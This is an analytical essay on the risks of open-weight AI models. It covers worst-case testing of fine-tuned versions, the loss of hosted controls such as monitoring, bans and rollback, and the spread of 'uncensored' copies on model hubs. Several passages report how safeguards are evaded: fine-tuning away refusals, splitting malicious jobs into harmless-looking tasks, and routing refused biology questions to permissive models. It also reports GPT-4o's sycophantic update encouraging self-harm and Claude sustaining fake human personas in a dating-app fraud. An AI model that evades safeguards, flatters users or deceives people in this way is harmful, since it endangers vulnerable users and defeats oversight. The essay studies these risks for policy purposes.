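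Most people won't try to remove a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to do so, though it identifies highly motivated malicious users as a concern. This is a good reason not to treat the worst altered version of a model as typical. But users' lack of skill offers less protection once a skilled user shares an altered version with people who could not have made it. A company may also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it adapts the model to its own work, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

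A public demonstration becomes less informative over time, even if the model file is never altered. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that later techniques, such as having a model reason in repeated steps, have raised performance significantly above what developers had advertised. They consider such untapped abilities poorly understood for open-weight models. A model that could not complete a harmful task in its first month might complete it a few years later with the same weights and better software.

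People's requests also change. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more within the life of one ChatGPT model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the service may explain part of that. OpenAI can repeat its measurements after release and compare them with its forecast, but when people run downloaded models privately, nobody, including the developer, has the records needed to do this.

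### Testing the worst version someone could make

Since users can alter a downloadable model, testing only the original leaves out much of what a release makes possible. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. They recommend that developers assess what a well-resourced user could get a model to do through fine-tuning. For a hosted model, they think a developer can reasonably test the service as it will run, with its monitoring and refusal training in place.

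Users of a downloadable model can be divided into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. A release gives all of them the same file. A professional team can make a dangerous version and pass it on to ordinary users, so a test that models only ordinary users will underestimate what those users may eventually have. The developer can't withdraw the file if this happens. It therefore makes sense to test the most dangerous version that someone could plausibly make. If that version would add little to the risk, the developer can be less concerned about weaker ones.

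Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained one of them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, with access to a web browser for the biology tasks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the result fell short of the level OpenAI classes as high risk when tested. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company kept these altered versions internal. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

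These tests come much closer than a demonstration to measuring the risk of a download, but they can't establish an upper limit on it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) points out that the worst behaviour found by testing a model's answers is only a lower bound on the worst it could do, because testers can't try every input and attackers may be able to change the model. Tse and colleagues accept this for ordinary tests but say that tests of altered versions supply "tighter upper bounds". That claim is too strong, because when testers fail to make a dangerous version, somebody with more skill or a better technique may still succeed.

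A failed attempt is most informative when the testers are clearly better equipped than the people they are worried about. OpenAI could make this argument in 2025 because it used its own specialists and training systems. The argument would be less convincing from a small developer whose model is available to large states, or from any developer several years after release. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but cannot prove safety. Zhang (2026), who quotes him in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, wants developers to specify before each test how much skill, money, equipment and time they assume an attacker has.

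Few developers clearly describe the attacker they assume. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve developers. One, from Magic, described an attacker with the ability of a talented computer-science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Others used undefined labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and some did not describe an attacker at all. Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, had largely published nothing of this kind. The assumed attacker affects the result. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, an attacker who stopped after one answer would have succeeded on less than 2% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B, while one prepared to generate 10,000 answers would have succeeded on about three quarters of them.

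Even when the attacker is clearly defined, testers can't try every way of altering a model. Casper and colleagues found that small differences in the training data and settings can change the result, and that a safeguard that survives one kind of alteration may fail against another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that developers need to assess open-weight models in the worst case, but researchers still don't know how to do so rigorously.

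Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's training, tools or form of release. This would at least prevent a developer from using test results from a chat service to justify publishing the weights. Retesting is less useful once people have downloaded the weights, because the developer may learn of a danger but can no longer remove the copies.

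Worst-case testing also omits information that a random sample is good at providing. It shows what someone could do with a model, but not how many people will do it or how much damage will follow. Two models whose worst versions are equally dangerous could lead to very different amounts of harm if one is cheap to run and the other needs a data centre. Developers therefore need evidence about both what a model can do and how people use it, but evidence about use is mostly missing when people run models privately.

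### What demonstrations do well

A demonstration can be valuable without predicting all later use. It can prove that a model is capable of something, and people without technical training can see the result for themselves. Four trials gave a commenter good reason to object to GPT-4chan. A lawmaker who watches a model clone a voice or write a convincing fraudulent email can ask whether existing law covers it without knowing the exact failure rate.

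Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, gave similar reasons for initially leaving GPT-4chan available. He thought the model would draw attention to the risks of such systems and let the field compare it with others, including GPT-3. Most of this didn't require releasing the weights, since the video drew attention to the model and researchers could already test GPT-3 through hosted access. He also hoped the model would help researchers study the darker parts of the web, which is a better reason to release the weights because some of that work requires examining the model's internals.

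If visitors find a serious problem on a hosted page, the warning stays public even after the provider closes the page. Outsiders can learn more from a hosted model that they can test at scale. Williams and colleagues tested their method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead of OpenAI's private records. With 100,000 conversations per model, their estimates of how often three GPT-5 models misbehaved were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. The researchers correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. This result is modest, but an outside group could run the same kind of check through a programming interface, without access to the weights.

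## The controls a developer loses when the weights are downloaded

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists seven things a company can do when it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these to a copy that someone runs privately, because the requests never reach its servers.

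The table shows where each of ten controls runs on a hosted service and what can replace it when someone runs a downloaded copy privately.

| Control | Where it runs on a hosted service | What can replace it in a private run |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Sign-up and payment systems | At most, one check before a gated download |
| Usage limits | The servers that receive requests | The limits of the user's hardware |
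| Input and output filters | Separate programs alongside the model | Filters the user chooses to install |
| Misuse monitoring | The provider's records of use | Nothing |
| Account bans | The provider's account system | Nothing |
| Reports to authorities | The provider's investigation team | Reports from victims and witnesses |
| Labels on generated content | The software that delivers the output | Labels the user chooses to keep |
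| Patches | The provider's copy of the model and filters | A new version the user can ignore |
| Rollback | The provider's copy of the model | An older version, if the user wants it |
| Withdrawal | The provider's servers | Removal from model hubs, which leaves existing copies |

Another company that hosts the downloaded model can apply its own version of these controls to its customers. The last column is about people who run the model themselves.

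### Identity checks and usage limits

A provider can ask customers who they are when they open an account or at any time afterwards. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes identity checks on existing accounts. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale of access or use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans the accounts that fail.

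Identity checks also let a provider vary what it offers each user. Some cybersecurity requests could as easily come from a defender as an attacker. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that Anthropic sends the riskier ones through a verification programme so that defenders can keep working. A developer can't distinguish between users this way once they have downloaded the weights.

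To enforce usage limits, a server counts each account's requests and refuses or delays any beyond a set number. This doesn't prevent large-scale misuse, but it makes it more conspicuous, because using thousands of accounts gives the developer more chances to notice a pattern. Anthropic says that people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba collected Claude's answers to train Alibaba's own models, at a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 860 exchanges a day per account. Anthropic found and banned the accounts, although the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool of accounts. A person running a downloaded model needs no accounts and can generate text as fast as the hardware allows.

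### Filters and monitoring

A filter checks one request or answer at a time, while monitoring compares many of them and can reveal misuse when each request looks harmless by itself. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who built spying software aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the job into small tasks that looked like ordinary web development. Anthropic could reconstruct the project because it could see the sessions on all of the user's accounts, which were spread across 16 single-member organisations.

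Monitoring also shows how misuse changes over time. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to classify. The share of users they rated as medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. Anthropic used the findings to update its filters. Developers have no such figures for downloaded models that people run privately when they decide which misuse to guard against in their next model.

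A developer can publish a filter together with the weights, but a user who doesn't want the filter can leave it out. Casper and colleagues still consider such safeguards very valuable to release alongside a model. OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that some companies will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's products. A bank that builds a customer service tool on gpt-oss has good reason to do so.

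These controls also reduce privacy for people who have done nothing wrong, because a provider that can see misuse can see legitimate requests too. Anthropic claims that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. One customer, an engineer working for a large Chinese state-owned company, had typed in internal code and working passwords from several companies, all of which reached Anthropic, a foreign competitor of Moonshot. If the engineer had run Kimi on their own machines, the code and passwords would have stayed there.

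### Bans and reports to authorities

Anthropic's report, published on 10 September 2026, includes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The same research could also lead to vaccines or medicines. The people are working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. The company withheld their names, institutions and countries.

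The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to give the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus new properties that could make it more dangerous. They appeared to be civilians but planned to work at a military research institute. This combination seemed worrying, so Anthropic investigated further, even though the filter had blocked every exchange about the application. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had disguised the traffic, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities.

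If the applicants had used a downloaded model privately, the developer would have had no blocked request to investigate, no platform to find and nothing to tell the authorities. Someone else, such as a colleague or the body that received the application, might have raised the alarm, but only if they recognised the danger themselves.

The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, and Anthropic's filters mostly let the work through. The company had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop specialists from studying new compounds. It banned these accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. A company could enforce such a rule without reading any conversations, but the conversations showed why the work deserved attention. In the fifth case, the researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague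 in progress reports.

It is unclear how much danger the bans averted. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that Claude is about to bring about a biological threat. In the second case, on bird flu, it judged that Claude's help had been mainly clerical. Anthropic wrote that laboratory tests of its models "cannot concretely demonstrate" real-world weapons use, and it presents the cases as a kind of evidence that such tests can't provide. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* mistakenly applies that quotation to the cases themselves. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument, because it sells hosted access, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations. But even if Anthropic overreacted, it had to see how Claude was being used before it could react.

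Anthropic reports that a subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards and can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's part in the work, but the finished platform kept running because it uses local models on the customer's premises.

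### Labels on generated content

Labels help people recognise AI output. A provider can add a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the text or image itself, or attach information about the file's origin. Tse and colleagues point out that a hosted service can label everything it delivers, while people can run a downloaded model without any labelling software. A developer can try to build labelling into the weights, but users can remove that too.

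The harm falls mostly on people who never use the model. Social media platforms and fact-checkers find it harder to pick out fake images or mass-produced text, and investigators find it harder to trace them. Labels from hosted services still help confirm that something is artificial, but a missing label doesn't show that a photograph is real, because people can generate unlabelled content with downloaded models.

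### Patches, rollback and withdrawal

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offers through ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company regarded this as a possible risk to users' mental health. Casper and colleagues add that outside evaluators found the model encouraging self-harm.

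OpenAI began rolling back the GPT‑4o update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's announcement of the rollback, says people were by then using an earlier, more balanced version while OpenAI tested fixes. ChatGPT users didn't have to install anything or even know there had been a problem.

In August of the same year, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. According to Casper and colleagues, the model soon had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI had acknowledged in the model card that, after release, attackers could alter the model and OpenAI would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

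Suppose users had discovered that gpt-oss-120b encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could have published a corrected version, warned the public and asked Hugging Face to remove the old files. This would have helped, because fewer new users would have found the faulty version and companies hosting the model would probably have replaced it. But anyone who already had the file would have needed to hear about the problem and decide to switch, and someone who wanted the harmful behaviour would have kept the old file. Tse and colleagues point out that even when users mean well, a flaw in a popular model can persist in many products whose makers never install the fix.

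The April episode also shows why some people prefer a copy of their own. OpenAI could change everyone's model, which let it correct the fault in a few days but had also let it introduce the fault. A person who privately runs an older version doesn't receive a bad update.

A developer can also retire a hosted model. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's second case used Claude Sonnet 4 until Anthropic retired it, then moved to Claude Haiku 4.5. Filters on the company's stronger models had already confined the researcher to its weakest ones. Anthropic was therefore limiting the researcher's choice of models before it banned the account.

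### How hosted controls fail

Hosted controls fail too, as defenders of open release often point out. People find prompts that get past a hosted model's refusals. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers used a provider's fine-tuning service to remove a closed model's refusals. Toh and Jain argue that a provider can detect this abuse and cut off access, while the developer of a downloaded model can do neither. That is true, although the provider may still miss the abuse.

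In one of Anthropic's cases, its filters and refusals failed almost completely. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which people disclosed serious illness or distress. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Anthropic eventually found and banned the accounts, and shared details with Apple, Google and other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

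Bans can also fail. The operator of the platform in the chikungunya case returned within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. The platform's scientists also continued to reach Claude through services that kept no record of their requests. With such a service, the provider can still cut off access but has much less evidence for deciding whether to do so.

The operator had also changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. A downloaded model could answer those questions without any provider seeing them. In another case, a defence researcher in China had already connected targeting software, built with Claude's help, to a model running on an internal network.

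Hosted controls are therefore less reliable than a list of them suggests. Their main advantage is that a provider can respond when they fail. Anthropic, for example, used the failures it discovered to improve its filters and look for similar accounts.

### How long misuse can continue

A simple model shows why this matters:

expected incidents = r × t

Here r is the number of harmful incidents a month, and t is the number of months the misuse can continue. Suppose someone causes 10 incidents a month. If a provider stops them after half a month, the expected total is 5. If the person instead has a downloaded copy that stays useful for 24 months, the expected total is 240, or 48 times as many.

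These figures are illustrative, though half a month is realistic for some misuse of hosted models. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks, and the bird flu researcher used Claude over several weeks. But Anthropic discovered both cases, and misuse that a provider never notices could last as long as misuse of a downloaded copy.

The calculation also assumes that a ban is permanent, which it often isn't. If a banned user has a 90% chance of returning after each ban, they will have ten spells of use on average:

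5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 incidents

On the other side, 240 is too high if the copy becomes less attractive as better models appear. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by 6 to 12 months, so a copy may be out of date well before two years have passed. If its use for harm halves every six months, the total over 24 months is:

10 × (6 ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2⁻⁴) ≈ 81 incidents

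| Assumptions | Expected incidents |
|---|---|
| Hosted, permanent ban after half a month | 5 |
| Hosted, 90% chance of return after each ban | 50 |
| Downloaded, use halves every six months for 24 months | 81 |
| Downloaded, steady use for 24 months | 240 |

The gap between hosted and downloaded models can thus be very large or fairly small, depending on how well bans work and how quickly people lose interest in old copies. The lower figure for a downloaded model may also understate the misuse, because people who abandon an old copy may continue with a newer download.

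For a very rare and very serious harm, the chance of at least one incident is more informative than the expected number of incidents. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate r, the chance of at least one in time t is 1 − e⁻ʳᵗ. At an average of one incident every 100 months, that chance is about 0.5% over half a month and 21% over 24 months. A provider that ends access quickly removes most of the risk, even though it would probably have seen no incident either way.

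All these examples use the same r for hosted and downloaded models, but the two rates could differ in either direction. Running a model privately takes some skill and suitable hardware, which deters many people, while hosted filters stop some attempts that would succeed on a downloaded copy. The calculation also doesn't subtract incidents that people would have caused anyway with another tool.

### What remains after the download

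Some protections are built into the weights. Refusal training is one, but users can undo it. Knowledge that the developer left out of the training data stays missing unless someone adds it. Beyond these protections, the developer and the public have to rely on licence terms and ordinary law.

To enforce a licence, the developer must first learn that someone has broken it, then show that the person used its model, identify them, and bring a claim in a court with jurisdiction over them. Tse and colleagues observe that developers can't trace instances of misuse back to a source, so they will usually fail at the first or second step when someone runs the model privately. Licences work better against companies that openly sell products based on the model than against anonymous fraudsters, because these companies have names, addresses and customers, as well as reputations and assets to protect.

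Some licences prohibit very little. NVIDIA lists gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and share the model for any purpose. The licence describes these permissions as irrevocable. OpenAI would have little to enforce under this licence, even against someone it could identify.

Ordinary law covers more, because fraud, harassment and breaking into computers are crimes in most countries whatever software the offender uses, and prosecutors don't need the developer's help to bring a case. Offenders also leave traces outside the model. One French-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report ran a shop for stolen payment cards on a web address that imitated the French national police, and exposed the address of one of the servers used for the thefts. Investigators could have followed those leads even if the criminal had used a private copy of a model.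 They can do much less about large volumes of anonymous abuse, because the victims may not know who sent it or that a model wrote it.

The law also offers little protection when the offender is outside its reach or works for the state. Anthropic says the consultant in the Mali case designed the surveillance platform to bypass rules that require a court order for certain records. The customer was the intelligence service, and people whose records it collects secretly are unlikely to know they have grounds to complain.

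Even when the authorities could act, they may find out very late. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets. It could tell that the group had test-fired a rocket, and that the test had apparently failed, because the engineers returned to Claude within hours to work out why. They kept some of what they had gained after the ban, because they had already built simulation software that runs offline. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and other investigators have usually uncovered such programmes by piecing together public sources and recovered hardware. If a group does all its work with a downloaded model, investigators still have to rely on that evidence, and they may not recover any hardware until someone has fired the weapon.

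## How copies and altered versions spread

Hugging Face's block on GPT-4chan did not affect the copies people had put on other sites. Most models spread with less controversy because their developers want people to share them. People who pass a model on may also compress it, fine-tune it or merge it with others, so later users may run a version that has been changed several times and that the developer never tested.

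### From the developer's upload to a distant user

Developers usually publish models on a hub such as Hugging Face, which had 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). A repository is the page and files for one upload. A popular model can have dozens of repositories because anyone who downloads it can upload a copy or an altered version under another name.

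Developers can also release models through peer-to-peer sharing, in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Mistral lawfully released its own model, Mixtral 8x7B, this way in December 2023. It used BitTorrent, which NTIA notes was designed to escape control by any single party. The system works equally well for a leaked model, such as Meta's LLaMA in 2023. BitTorrent programs normally upload pieces while they download, so most people who get a file this way also help to distribute it. The file stays available as long as the people online have all its pieces between them.

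A large model won't fit on most home computers at its original size, so other people compress it and upload the smaller file. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a study for 10a Labs, covers models with their safeguards removed that were uploaded to Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. Only 24% of the accounts that published such models also published compressed copies. Other accounts did most of the compressing, apparently without coordinating with the people who had altered the models. One of these accounts takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with users.

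Users also upload models that they have fine-tuned or merged, and other users then compress, fine-tune or merge those. Tse and colleagues report that the original model's restrictions on use don't reliably carry over to the altered versions people upload.

Using a copied or altered model takes little skill. Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer, lets users download a model from its registry with a single command. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that used or recommended a model without safeguards. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions and 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. The developers of 110 projects connected a model to the messaging service Telegram, where people can talk to it without downloading anything.

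Suppose a developer publishes a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. A programmer removes its safeguards and uploads the result. Someone else compresses that version to 4 GB, and a third person builds a chat program around it. A teenager on another continent then installs the program. These people never need to meet, and only the programmer needs to know how to alter a model.

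### Why one altered version can serve many people

Tse and colleagues describe four tiers of user, and the table shows what each tier can do with an open-weight model.

| Tier | What people in it can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run a model as they find it, with existing software and published ways around its refusals |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine with public tools |
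| Professional teams | Fine-tune all of a model's weights, connect it to other software and improve the whole system |
| Well-resourced actors | Match the original developer's expertise, money and computing power, and add data of their own |

Sharing lets less skilled people use what more skilled people have made. Suppose 10,000 people want a version of a model without its safeguards, and 100 of them have the skill to make one. If nobody shares, at most 100 people will have one. But if each of the 100 has an independent 5% chance of publishing the result, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, and then all 10,000 can have it. A shortage of skill therefore protects the public only if nearly all the skilled people don't share their work.

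People can also gain abilities that only a higher tier used to have. In late 2025 a programmer released software that automated the removal of safeguards. Garcia and colleagues calculate that uploads of newly altered models to Hugging Face rose from about 89 a month before the release to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of accounts publishing them rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

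More altered models did not automatically lead to more use. The number of new GitHub projects built on such models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but growth began to accelerate months before the automated software appeared. Garcia and colleagues attribute the acceleration to improvements in Ollama. Their only evidence is that the two happened around the same time, but the explanation is plausible because most people who build a chat program want a model they can install easily and need only a few good ones to choose from.

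About 41% of the uploads in the study had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and consumer graphics cards. Most people lack the hardware to run the largest models, and Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to pose most of the misuse risk from those.

### The chance that nobody re-posts a withdrawn model

Suppose a hub removes a model after k people have downloaded it. Each holder has a probability p of posting a copy somewhere public, and so a probability 1 − p of not posting one. If the holders decide independently, these probabilities multiply:

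chance that nobody re-posts = (1 − p)ᵏ ≈ e⁻ᵏᵖ

The approximation is close when p is small. GPT-4chan had about 1,400 downloads before the block. If that meant 1,400 holders, each with a 0.5% chance of re-posting:

0.995¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

The chance that nobody re-posts is about 0.1%. If each holder has only a 0.05% chance of re-posting, the chance that nobody does rises to about 50%. The table shows the same calculation for smaller and larger groups.

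| Holders | p = 0.5% | p = 0.05% | p = 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1,400 | 0.1% | 50% | 93% |
| 100,000 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.7% |

A takedown has a fair chance of working for an obscure model but almost none for a popular one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, had more than 3 million downloads a month. Even if only 100,000 people kept a copy and one in 20,000 of them was willing to share it, someone would almost certainly share it.

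Nobody knows the true value of p, and the independence assumption is doubtful. News of a takedown may prompt many holders to re-post at once, while a threat of legal action may deter all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the takedown causes an outcry and each holder re-posts with probability 0.99%, and a 50% chance that it attracts little notice and the probability is only 0.01%. The average probability is still 0.5%, but the chance that none of the 1,400 holders re-posts rises to about 43%, because in the quiet case there is an 87% chance that nobody does.

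By contrast, if holders decide independently but some are much keener to re-post than others, the chance that nobody re-posts is lower than the formula gives for their average p. If even one holder is certain to re-post, that chance is zero.

The formula also covers only one round, but hubs can remove re-posted copies too. If each public copy is downloaded d times before its removal, those downloads lead to d × p further public copies on average. Public copies tend to disappear if that number is below one and to multiply if it is above one. With p at 0.5%, the threshold is 200 downloads per copy, and with p at 0.05% it is 2,000. A hub can't do much about people's willingness to re-post, but it can reduce d by removing copies quickly. People will still have private copies, and someone may re-post the model years later.

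A re-posted copy also has to reach people before it does much harm. GitHub told NTIA that "the default state is obscurity" even for publicly available material, and that wide availability depends on platforms that help people discover it. Removing a model from the main hub may therefore keep it from thousands of casual users, though not from someone determined to find it. This is a good argument for takedowns, but the formula ignores it and counts a takedown as a complete failure if a copy remains on a forgotten website.

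### What a download count measures

The 1,400 in this calculation is the number of downloads, which may differ a lot from the number of holders. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the company counts requests for certain files, by default a small settings file that comes with a model. It does this because a large model may consist of many files, and counting each one would inflate the total. Every request for the chosen files counts, including one that asks only for details such as the file's size without fetching it.

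The download figures don't distinguish between users, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. A developer who downloads a model on three machines adds three to the count, and a company whose servers download it every time they start may add hundreds a day. Copying a whole repository of compressed files can also add several downloads at once, because the hub counts each file in the most common compressed format separately.

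Hugging Face's download count leaves out copies that people pass on by BitTorrent, on portable drives or through other hubs. A university that downloads a model once may let thousands of students use it. The number of people with access could therefore be higher or lower than the number of downloads.

If the average downloader of GPT-4chan downloaded it twice, 700 people had copies rather than 1,400. If each had a 0.5% chance of re-posting it, the chance that nobody did was about 3% instead of 0.1%. This hardly changes the conclusion that someone was likely to re-post it, though it might for a model with 50 downloads.

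Researchers with better data can remove some of the repetition. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records, which go back to June 2020 and exclude duplicates, and warns that the public figures are less precise. An organisation can also pay for anonymised logs of requests for the models it has published on Hugging Face. Neither record shows what happened to a file after it left Hugging Face's servers.

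Public counts are still useful for comparing models and following trends. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and found over 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026, an average of 2 million each. These downloads can't all come from different people, but they do indicate heavy use.

### How many versions lack safeguards

Garcia and colleagues searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published, which gave them 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 then classified each one and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 were 3,471 models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed or weakened, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, 547 merged models and 178 collections of training data.

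The total is under 0.5% of the repositories on Hugging Face at the time. It is uncertain because no person checked GPT-5's classifications and the search left out other hubs and private sharing. Garcia and colleagues cite two counts from 2025, made with different methods, of 8,608 and about 11,000 such models, so the order of magnitude is probably right. A label also doesn't guarantee that a model will answer every request. In the study that found 8,608, the altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

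None of these numbers measures how many people use the models. Garcia and colleagues counted uploads and did not report downloads, so a version that nobody ran counts as much as a popular one. They also tried to classify the GitHub projects by purpose, again probably using GPT-5, in a single pass that no human checked. That pass labeled 25% of the projects as explicitly malicious, meaning that they were for things like hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could have served legitimate or harmful purposes.

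There were, on average, 2.4 compressed copies for every altered original. One account's 192 altered models had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while the rest averaged fewer than two. Garcia and colleagues conclude that removing an original doesn't meaningfully reduce its availability, because the copies stay up under other accounts. But all 8,164 copies they counted were also on Hugging Face, and the company could delete every one it identified. It couldn't delete copies on other hubs or on people's own machines.

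Three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies. Acting against these accounts would affect far more copies than acting against the same number of people who alter models, most of whom had published only one. It could also remove a lot of harmless material, because one of these accounts had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and the study identified only 364 of them as lacking safeguards. Another, with 936 such copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after Garcia and colleagues collected their data. They write that its models persist elsewhere as further copies, but they don't report how many of the 936 they could still find.

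### What Hugging Face removes

In November 2026 Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reported that in July Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) relays the findings in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. The number is lower than the 12,360 that Garcia and colleagues had found by March, but this doesn't show that such models had become rarer, because Transformer counted only models with particular labels, while Garcia and colleagues' count includes material that GPT-5 recognised from other clues.

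Hugging Face's content policy forbids models for damaging computer systems, breaking into them or generating malicious code. In early October the company removed a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive cyber operations. According to 何, the uploader's other models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

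On this account of the policy, the rule depends on what a model is for. A model that answers every request doesn't obviously break the rule, even if it will write malware when asked. The rule is easiest to enforce against uploaders who announce a forbidden purpose, which gives other uploaders with such a purpose a reason not to mention it.

Enforcement has been patchy for image models too. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that the company had removed some of the tools that journalists reported but still hosted many others, and that most of the accounts involved appeared to remain. Only 3% of the site's trial pages that the non-profit AI Forensics audited in 2026 had any moderation of their output, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

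A hub with millions of repositories can't examine each one by hand. Casper and colleagues point out that even automated testing is hard at this scale, because the models differ in design and new ones arrive constantly. People also disagree about what to remove. A developer of software for removing safeguards claims that most demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but thinks free release carries obvious risks and wants Hugging Face to discuss its hosting policy. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits are worth the risks. Both sides are largely guessing about who uses these models, though better figures might not settle the argument.

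### Servers that people run themselves

Another way to measure the spread of models is to look for computers running them. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it is on, but users can open it to the internet, deliberately or by mistake. *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day search for these open servers by SentinelLABS (the research unit of the security company SentinelOne) and the internet-scanning company Censys. The Hacker News (2026) reported the results in January.

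The scans found 175,108 different servers in 130 countries, a little over 30% of them in China. The researchers saw 36% of the servers only once, while about 23,000 turned up more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. The total therefore overstates how many were available at any one time. It may also overstate the number of machines, because home internet connections often change address and the same computer could then appear as a new server.

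However, a scan can't find servers that are kept private, as Ollama's are by default, and this one didn't cover people who use other software. The study shows that many people run models on their own equipment, but 175,108 isn't an estimate of how many do.

Most of the models on these servers had been copied and compressed. Of the formats SentinelLABS observed, 72% used four bits per parameter, while 19% used 16 bits, a common size before compression. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most widespread size, appearing on 26% of servers. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the three leading families by every count the researchers used. Thousands of server owners thus depended on a few developers, who did not know where their models were running.

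At least 201 of the servers, about 0.1%, gave their models standard "uncensored" instructions. The researchers could read only the instructions that a server revealed, and they didn't test whether the models themselves had lost their refusal training. The figure is therefore a minimum, and it is weak evidence of how common misuse is.

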